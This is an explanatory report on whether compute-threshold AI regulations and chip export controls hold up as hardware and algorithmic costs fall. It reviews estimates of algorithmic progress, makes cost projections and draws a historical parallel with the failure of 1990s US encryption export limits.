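# Can compute-based AI controls survive falling hardware and algorithmic costs?

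## What are compute-based AI controls, and which costs are falling?

Compute-based AI controls are laws and export rules that govern artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", used to train and run it. The term covers both the specialised chips and the number of arithmetic operations they perform. Some controls attach legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. Others restrict who may buy the fastest chips. Governments began to adopt both in the early 2020s, when the most capable models were generally the ones that had taken the most computation to train. Both rely on numerical thresholds, and the level of AI capability that a given threshold corresponds to changes as chips get cheaper and training methods improve.

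A fixed compute threshold, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, can miss a model that outperforms an older one above the threshold. The Act's current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, is above that threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that its training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, though it labels the estimate low-precision. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates its training at 3.8 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold and less than a fifth of the GPT-4 figure. Yet V3.2-Exp scores 65.9 on an index that averages ten widely used tests, compared with 21.5 for GPT-4, according to *Catch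 up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

The comparison favours the newer model, V3.2-Exp, because it can work at length on each answer, so part of its score comes from computing power spent after training. The index also emphasises skills, such as operating software tools, that almost nobody trained models for in 2023. A fairer comparison is between Llama 3.1-405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, which followed in December. Llama performed comparably or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), although its training used better chips and took 30.84 million chip-hours, against 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give 2.9 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. Within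 five months, the training compute used for roughly the same ability fell from nearly four times the European threshold to less than a third of it.

### What the rules count

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, a run of digits with an exponent. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on such numbers, such as a single multiplication. The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

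FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares them to the distance a car has travelled and the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, about 4,100 A100s would take thirteen weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because chips in a large cluster do not sustain their rated speed.

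Developers can also work out the total from the design of the model. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and about four to correct the parameters afterwards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the estimate above. Some people have doubted DeepSeek's reported figures. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but the company is the only source for the number of tokens.

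Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model when it answers a user's request. A single request needs far less computation than a training run, but all the requests to a popular service can together use many times more than training did. The distinction between training and inference compute used to matter little for regulation, because a model's ability was mostly settled once training ended. It matters more now because reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can use more computation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains came increasingly from this extra inference compute and from refinements after the main training run. Thresholds based on training compute do not count the computation used to answer requests.

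### Why regulators chose compute

The case for compute-based controls begins with scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's loss (its average error in predicting data) falls smoothly as its developer uses more computation, data and parameters. Models with lower loss tend to have wider abilities, which create more ways to do harm. The number of operations used to train a model is therefore a crude proxy for its risk. Heim and Koessler defend it only as an initial filter for picking out models to examine more closely, and they would base the choice of safety measures on tests of the model itself.

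Even if tests track risk better than compute does, they need a trained model, and a count of users needs a released one. A developer can calculate training compute in advance because it settles the size of the model and the amount of data before training starts. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text that precedes its articles, rely on this. Pinsent Masons notes that providers should know they will cross the threshold before they finish the model, since training takes considerable planning. A run above a high threshold also costs millions of dollars, so the duties fall on companies that can afford to meet them, and not on universities and small firms.

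Outsiders can check the figure, at least in part. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can report how much computing a customer used without disclosing the model's design. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that satellite images can reveal a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training an AI model. A regulator needs reports from the owner to learn that, and such reports raise problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

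The remaining reason is that chips are physical objects made by very few firms. While one person uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can. Algorithms and trained models are files, which anyone with a copy can pass on at almost no cost. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands was the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Each of these is a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain handled by so few firms that a government can control it.

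Much of this case depends on the training method staying fixed, because scaling laws hold for a given method. Under that condition, a developer who cuts computation to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model, so Heim and Koessler count difficulty of circumvention among the advantages of compute. They acknowledge that better methods reduce the computation a given ability requires, but they class this as gradual progress, not evasion. The distinction matters less to a regulator, since a capable model falls below the threshold either way, although gradual progress does leave time to change the threshold.

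### Three jobs for a compute control

How much the drift matters depends on the purpose of the control. One purpose is to trigger scrutiny, as the AI Act does now. A provider whose model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. If the threshold becomes outdated, some capable models will escape review and some harmless ones will undergo it. Both errors can be corrected, and the drafters expected them. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

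Another purpose of these controls is to deny chips to a rival state or a criminal group. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The aim is to leave the rival with less computing power than it would otherwise have, so success doesn't depend on any single training run. As training comes to need less compute, the rival can do more with the chips it obtains. A shortage can still hurt. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but bans on chip shipments. Denial works differently against a criminal group, which doesn't need to keep pace with anyone, may need a dangerous ability only once, and can wait until that ability is cheap.

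The most ambitious purpose is to cap the size of training runs for everyone. Sastry and colleagues discuss one such proposal, "compute caps" that would physically limit the networking between chips so that nobody could connect enough of them for a very large run. Falling costs weaken this kind of control the most. A cap is meant to keep some level of ability out of reach, but each improvement in method brings that ability closer to what developers can achieve within the cap. To keep it out of reach, a government would have to keep lowering the cap, forbidding training runs that had been legal the year before.

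### Two falling costs and a rising bill

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out how money turns into ability in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys a budget of *b* operations, and that budget yields a model with performance *p*:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h is hardware price-performance, the computation that one dollar of hardware buys. It improves as manufacturers fit more transistors on a chip and design chips for the arithmetic that AI needs. The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Its improvement over time, called algorithmic progress, reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The name is a little misleading because much of the gain may come from better data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. The output of one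 function is the input to the other, so the savings multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and a new method needs half as many, an equally capable model costs a quarter as much to train.

DeepSeek-V3's designers reduced both the number of operations and the cost of each one. They divided much of the network into "experts" and sent each token through only a few of them, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. This requires fewer operations, which is algorithmic progress. The designers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory than longer ones and which chips process faster. This makes each operation cheaper without changing the number of operations.

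Cheaper hardware and better algorithms cause different problems for a regulator. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Cheaper hardware doesn't change how capable a model that much compute can produce, but it lets smaller organisations afford it, so a duty meant for a few rich companies spreads to others. Better algorithms reduce the law's reach, because a model of the same ability now takes fewer operations to train and falls below the threshold. A regulator who lowers the threshold to cover such models again will also cover more small developers.

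Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A developer who uses the same number of operations as before, with methods twice as efficient, has doubled effective compute. Catch-up progress is the algorithmic progress that reduces the compute a later developer needs to match an ability someone else has already achieved. Unlike the first developer, later ones know that the goal is attainable, and they can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Catch-up progress is the more relevant measure for anyone worried about the spread of a known dangerous ability.

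The leading developers are spending more even as hardware and algorithmic costs fall. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, by which more people can afford a given performance, from a performance effect, by which a given budget buys a better model. The same efficiency gains produce both, so a leader who adopts them can stay ahead of the followers even with a constant budget. Sastry and colleagues note that training runs have grown faster than chip prices have fallen, and they attribute the difference to investment in ever larger clusters. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, forty-six times the European threshold. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could carry out 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's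 every month.

Higher spending does not always go into larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues observe that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on a range of tests, though it probably took less compute to train. Companies also use compute for experiments and for serving users, which may not count toward any one model's training total.

### Earlier controls on dual-use technology

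AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it can be used for good or harm. In export law, the term usually refers to goods with both civilian and military uses. Dual-use technologies are hard to control because a ban would sacrifice their benefits, so governments look for a feature that separates dangerous uses from ordinary ones. They have often chosen something that was expensive at the time. Encryption, supercomputers and synthetic DNA are useful comparisons because in each case the expensive thing became cheap.

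For encryption, the feature was key length, the number of bits in the secret key that locks a message. Each added bit doubles the work of trying every key, so the protection a given length provides depends on the computing power available at the time. A legal limit in bits therefore goes out of date much as a threshold in FLOP does. Encryption methods are also knowledge, which is hard to restrict. Sastry and colleagues cite the failed American attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, a widely used encryption algorithm, as a warning to anyone hoping to control AI through algorithms instead of chips.

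Export limits on supercomputers resemble today's chip rules more closely, since they applied to physical machines and were based on speed. Until 2006 the American rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), while ordinary computers kept reaching speeds that only supercomputers had once reached.

The chokepoint for controlling synthetic DNA is the specialist companies that make it to order for laboratories. These companies can check both the sequence and the customer for signs of danger. The check works as long as customers have to use a supplier that performs it. But DNA has become much cheaper to make, and a benchtop synthesizer can let laboratories make it themselves, without a supplier.

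## How fast is the computing power needed for a given AI ability falling?

Estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given AI ability is falling range from about 3× to about 60× a year. Developers could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using a tenth of that compute after about two years at the 3× rate, or after just under seven months at the 60× rate. The estimates differ partly because data are thin and partly because researchers are measuring different things.

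Few developers publish their training compute, so the fall in compute needed for a given ability is hard to observe directly. Researchers instead estimate it from models' release dates, estimated training compute and scores on benchmarks (standard tests).

### Following the cheapest model at each level

The more direct method starts from a fixed level of ability, such as a score of 30 on some index. The researcher finds the first model to reach that level, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A straight line fitted to these models' training compute by release date, on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall. This measures catch-up progress, since every model after the first matches an ability that another model had already reached.

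Scher used this method in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (December 2025), combining Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with the ten-test index on which DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp far outscored GPT-4. Scher estimated a separate slope for each level of the index. At the median slope, the compute needed falls 16× a year, halving about every three months. An average that gives more weight to levels with more data is almost 60× a year, or a halving every two months.

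The individual slopes range from 2× a year at one ability level to nearly 30,000× at another. Each line is fitted to between two and eight models, so a single unusual model can change the slope considerably. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok-3, which had an enormous training run. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, though methods had not improved tenfold in that week. Errors in the compute estimates also affect the result more than they would affect an ordinary average, because the method selects the model that appears to have used the least compute. A couple of wrong entries pushed an early version of Scher's result to about 200×.

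The median is less sensitive than the mean to which models are included. When Scher removed Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the mean fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also suggests a fast rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a pace of about 40× a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers and needs more compute to run, which offsets some of the training savings. Scher expected a 20× decline over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

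### Fitting a statistical model

The other method is to fit an equation linking compute, ability and time to many models at once. The best-known result comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives almost the same range, 2 to 6.

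This figure is now mainly of historical interest. The data stop in 2023, before reasoning models, and cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. The equation also treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

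Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simpler equation and newer data. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability. They then related a model's ability *C* to its training compute *F*:

C = k log F + b

Here *k* is the ability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. Suppose *b* rises by Δb in a year. To keep *C* the same, log F must fall by Δb/k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of

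g = exp(Δb / k)

To find *k*, the researchers looked at families of models that share one training recipe, so differences in ability should come from compute alone. They had three families of four models each, all from Meta's Llama series. The average *k* was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297, which means the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

Twelve models are a weak basis for estimating *k*, and the result is very sensitive to *k*. Estimating *k* from Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. A low *k* means that extra compute improves ability only slightly, so better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. Allowing for the errors, Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range of 1× to 50× a year.

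Estimates from a larger dataset vary widely with the method used. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with separate terms for compute, release period and developer. They found that progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed by 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. They also tracked the least compute used by any model that scored at least 15 percent, after correcting for guesses, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over about two years, that minimum fell 50× among the major developers and nearly 8,000× with smaller ones included, or 7× and 90× a year.

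The gap arises because a line through the cheapest models follows the exceptional ones, some of which are specialised or tuned to the test, while an average across the field describes what a typical developer can do. Even within one company, and after allowing for release date, Mertens and colleagues found a 41× difference in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of the range. The exceptional models may matter more for the spread of a dangerous ability, if their scores reflect real ability.

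### Catch-up progress, frontier progress and price

Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best ability attainable with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure than catch-up progress because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with today's compute, and almost nobody has tested this. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold for the top models in their data. Up to early 2025, leading developers therefore advanced mainly by using more compute, while the developers behind them rapidly reduced the compute needed to reach a given ability.

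The estimated rate also depends on how ability is measured. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not reflect what a model learns in post-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A rate based on loss would show almost no progress across those three models. Benchmarks capture gains from post-training, but developers can also raise their scores by training for the test.

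Prices are a separate source of evidence. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running models through a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price. From April 2024 to late 2025, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell 5× to 10× a year. Competition and cheaper chips account for some of that. To remove their effect, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which leave sellers little room for a mark-up because anyone can host them, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3× a year.

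That 3× concerns inference compute, so it doesn't confirm the older 3× for training. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which raises the training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the match between the two figures as a coincidence and attributes most of the fall in inference cost to distillation. The rate of decline also varies widely around the average. In *The Price of Progress*, prices fell 31× a year for the highest band of scores on a graduate-level science test and only 1.7× a year for the lowest.

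Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates in February 2026 and found that they ranged from 1.1× to 300× a year, including their margins of error. Ho's best guess is 10×, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and Ho says it might change from day to day. It is still the most useful single figure, because it covers all stages of training and comes from someone who worked on several of the estimates and is frank about their faults. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard knowledge test, and a simple comparison of the two implies a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year.

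### Gains that appear only at large scale

None of these methods identifies the inventions behind the savings. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. One at a time, they removed improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, together reduced it by 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Both figures are far below the 22,000× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

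The researchers found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. For an easy target, the transformer needed 7.9× less compute than the LSTM. For a harder target, which took more compute to reach, it needed 29× less. If the gap keeps widening at the same rate, the move to transformers cut the compute needed by 352× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Developers gained another 3.7× at that scale by changing how they split extra compute between more parameters and more data. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year.

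At 10^16 FLOP the total gain may be only 20×. Gundlach and colleagues note that hardware improved by more than that over ten years of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Developers with small budgets may therefore gain much less from published methods than the headline rates suggest. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, uses an earlier version of the same results to estimate efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3× a year) with compute growing as it actually did, but only about every 13 months (1.9× a year) with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

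Some apparent progress therefore comes from using an old invention at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with increasingly large transformers that use the mixture-of-experts design found in DeepSeek-V3. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×. Gains of this kind would stop if training compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) develops this point in a formal model.

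This evidence comes from very small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that the researchers extrapolated across about five powers of ten. They also tested no changes to the training data. These models are far smaller than those that count as small in regulation. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a billion times larger than one of 10^16 FLOP, so a developer just under the threshold would still get most of the benefit of methods that work best at scale. The finding counts most against the idea that savings will continue at the same rate until dangerous models fit on a few chips.

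### Better data and distillation

The rival explanation is that most of the savings come from improvements in training data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The data improved largely through bigger web scrapes and better filters. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, held only about nine billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

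This explanation implies nearly the opposite for small developers. A small model has little capacity to spare, so it gains a lot from careful selection of its training text. Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less, because they can absorb poor text without much harm and need more text than a strict filter leaves. If so, data selection favours developers with small budgets, unlike new architectures, which favour those with large ones.

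Distillation, which trains one model to copy another, can reduce the compute needed even more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the ability of a model called BERT and took 3 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Laws that count only a model's own training compute also leave out the compute used to train the model it copied.

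Both explanations are probably partly right. Ho argues that data better explains recent improvements that came without much growth in training compute, but notes that some studies found fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models. Patel and Han found that data and recipes together gave only 1.57× a year, well below even the older 3× figure. Their experiment, like that of Gundlach and colleagues, left out reasoning, other post-training and synthetic data (text that models generate for training). If catch-up rates of 16× or more are real, much of the difference probably comes from what these experiments left out.

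### From a yearly rate to a date and a price

Suppose a model needs C₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Setting C(t) equal to a threshold *T* and solving for time gives

t = log₁₀(C₀ / T) / log₁₀(g)

A fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP takes 1/log₁₀(g) years, because C₀/T is 10 and its logarithm is 1. A hundredfold fall takes twice as long.

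| Yearly fall (g) | Where the rate comes from | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's interval | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 1 year | 1 × 10^24 |
| 16× | Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60× | Catch-up, 2023–2025, weighted mean | 6.7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

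The formula treats *g* as constant. If savings shrink at smaller scales, the requirement will fall more slowly as it gets smaller, so the two-year figures are least reliable at the highest rates. The times for a single tenfold fall depend less on *g* staying constant.

Hardware price-performance improves much more slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows by about 1.5× a year. This is an average over six decades of computing hardware, and AI chips may be improving faster or slower. The two savings multiply, so the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of 1.5*g* each year.

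This example assumes that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million today. Ho's best guess is that the computing power needed falls 10× a year, which together with cheaper hardware cuts the cost 15× a year. An equally capable model would then cost about $6.7 million after one year and $440,000 after two. At 3×, it would cost $22 million and $4.9 million. Cheaper hardware alone would reduce the cost only to $67 million after one year and $44 million after two. These figures cover only the final training run and exclude failed experiments, staff and any stronger model that a developer might distil from.

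### Is AI research by AI speeding up the fall?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the computing power needed for a given AI ability may be falling faster, and that AI systems may be contributing, but it is not yet enough to calculate a new yearly rate. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, an older and weaker model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread, says the figure includes post-training. Another user in the thread points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

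Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expected progress to accelerate as AI takes on more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains most of the progress at the frontier, but their data end in March 2025, and the balance may have changed since.

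OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, Radar Digital reports. Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so this does not measure efficiency directly. Improvement on measures of ability also did not speed up as much. Still, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that gains in compute efficiency make up a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

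The link to research done by AI is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. That suggests AI is making programmers more productive, but finding better training methods also requires testing ideas, and if many gains appear only at large scale, the tests need a lot of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this to be a minor obstacle. Davidson argues that companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their compute grows little in that time, so most of the gains they record would have come without extra scale.

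A faster rate can also have a more ordinary cause, such as a new technique. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the growth rate of Epoch AI's index of model ability nearly doubled in April 2024, at about the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs. Combined with figures for training compute, these reports would help outsiders tell a lasting acceleration from the effect of one new technique.

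## Why did limits on exported encryption fail, and what replaced them?

Cheaper computing has undermined a numerical limit in export law before. From 1992 the United States let companies export mass-market encryption software fairly easily if its keys were short, but usually required individual licences for stronger products. The government raised the limit on key length in 1998 and largely dropped it in January 2000. Falling computing costs explain part of this change, but other causes seem to have mattered more.

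### What a key length measures

Someone without the key to an encrypted message can try every possible string of bits until the message becomes readable, a method called brute force. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion, which is 2^16 or 65,536 times as many. On average the attacker finds the right key halfway through, so the expected time is

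time = 2^(k−1) / r

where *k* is the key length and *r* is the number of keys tested per second. This assumes that the cipher has no flaw that allows a shortcut.

A popular version of Moore's law holds that the computing power available for a given cost doubles every 18 months. At that pace, an attacker with a fixed budget can break keys one bit longer every 18 months. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so it would become breakable 24 years later.

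In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (January 1996), Blaze, Diffie and five other cryptographers and computer scientists compared the cost of an attack using programmable chips that anyone could buy with the cost using chips designed for the task.

| Attacker's budget | Equipment | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
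| $10,000 | Off-the-shelf chips | 12 minutes | 1.5 years |
| $300,000 | Off-the-shelf chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

With the hardware's cost spread over three years of constant use, finding a 40-bit key would cost about eight cents with the off-the-shelf chips, and finding a 56-bit key would cost about $38 with custom chips. The group recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years, because Moore's law would cancel about 14 bits over that time.

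Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so a seller saved almost nothing by offering the weaker product.

All these figures are for ciphers in which the sender and receiver share one key. Public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers set up a secret key over an open line, needs much longer keys because attackers know better methods than trying every value. Export law therefore set a separate limit of 512 bits for public keys, but keys of that size were weak despite their length.

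### From munitions licences to a 40-bit allowance

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption equipment were armies or governments, and American law classed all of it as munitions. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the product and the customer. Approval took weeks or months, and officials could refuse even if the buyer could easily get something similar elsewhere. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) traces how this system broke down. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography and also worked on the 1996 cost estimates. He and Landau were both at the computer maker Sun Microsystems.

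Civilian encryption grew in the 1970s from academic work on public keys and from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the government adopted in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to gain legal control over research in the field but got only a voluntary system in which researchers could submit papers for comment. Officials could still control products through export rules, because a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and so had to build things it could export.

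In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up approval for products using two of its ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress had requested, found no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and judged that it was most likely a political compromise. Diffie and Landau estimated that an ordinary personal computer could already break a 40-bit key in about a month. Even so, the NSA had reason to dislike the deal, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select messages for recording, and even weak encryption interferes with that selection if enough people use it.

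At about the same time, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code, its human-readable instructions, as a book in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government did not challenge the book. In 1994 officials had let a textbook containing complete encryption programs be exported without a licence but required one for the same programs on a diskette.

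The government also tried a form of control that did not depend on short keys. In 1993 it proposed replacing DES with an 80-bit cipher called Clipper. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each key, split into parts that they could combine to read messages. Clipper would have given users much stronger protection against everyone else, and faster computers would not have reduced the government's access. The government made Clipper an official standard, but few people bought it.

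### Breaking the permitted keys

Public demonstrations soon showed that the permitted keys gave little protection. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, decrypted an order form that Netscape's web software had encrypted with a 40-bit key. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, according to the National Research Council. That August, a group of about 200 people solved a similar challenge in 31.8 hours, according to Richard Clayton of Cambridge. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000.

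RSA Data Security then offered prizes for breaking keys of several lengths. On 28 January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, announced the solution to the 40-bit challenge three and a half hours after the contest opened. The decrypted message was "This is why you should use a longer key." Goldberg used about 250 idle university workstations, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour (Goldberg 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy*). A complete search at that speed would have taken 11 hours, so the quick result depended only modestly on luck. Because the university already had the machines, the search cost almost nothing.

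Longer keys took days or months to break. RSA Data Security (1997) announced that a doctoral student in Switzerland had solved the 48-bit challenge on 10 February 1997, thirteen days after it opened, using a network of 3,500 computers. In October, The New York Times (1997) reported that volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet had needed about 250 days to break a 56-bit key. A later volunteer effort broke DES, which also used 56-bit keys, in 39 days.

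These networks were large and public, and officials still maintained that reading one DES message would take months on a multimillion-dollar network. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to disprove this. In July 1998 EFF announced that the machine had found a DES key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second, and had cost less than $250,000. The machine was an ordinary personal computer connected to custom chips. According to a description from Rambus, the chips held more than 37,000 search units, which discarded almost all the wrong keys, and the computer checked the rest. Most of the money went on research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

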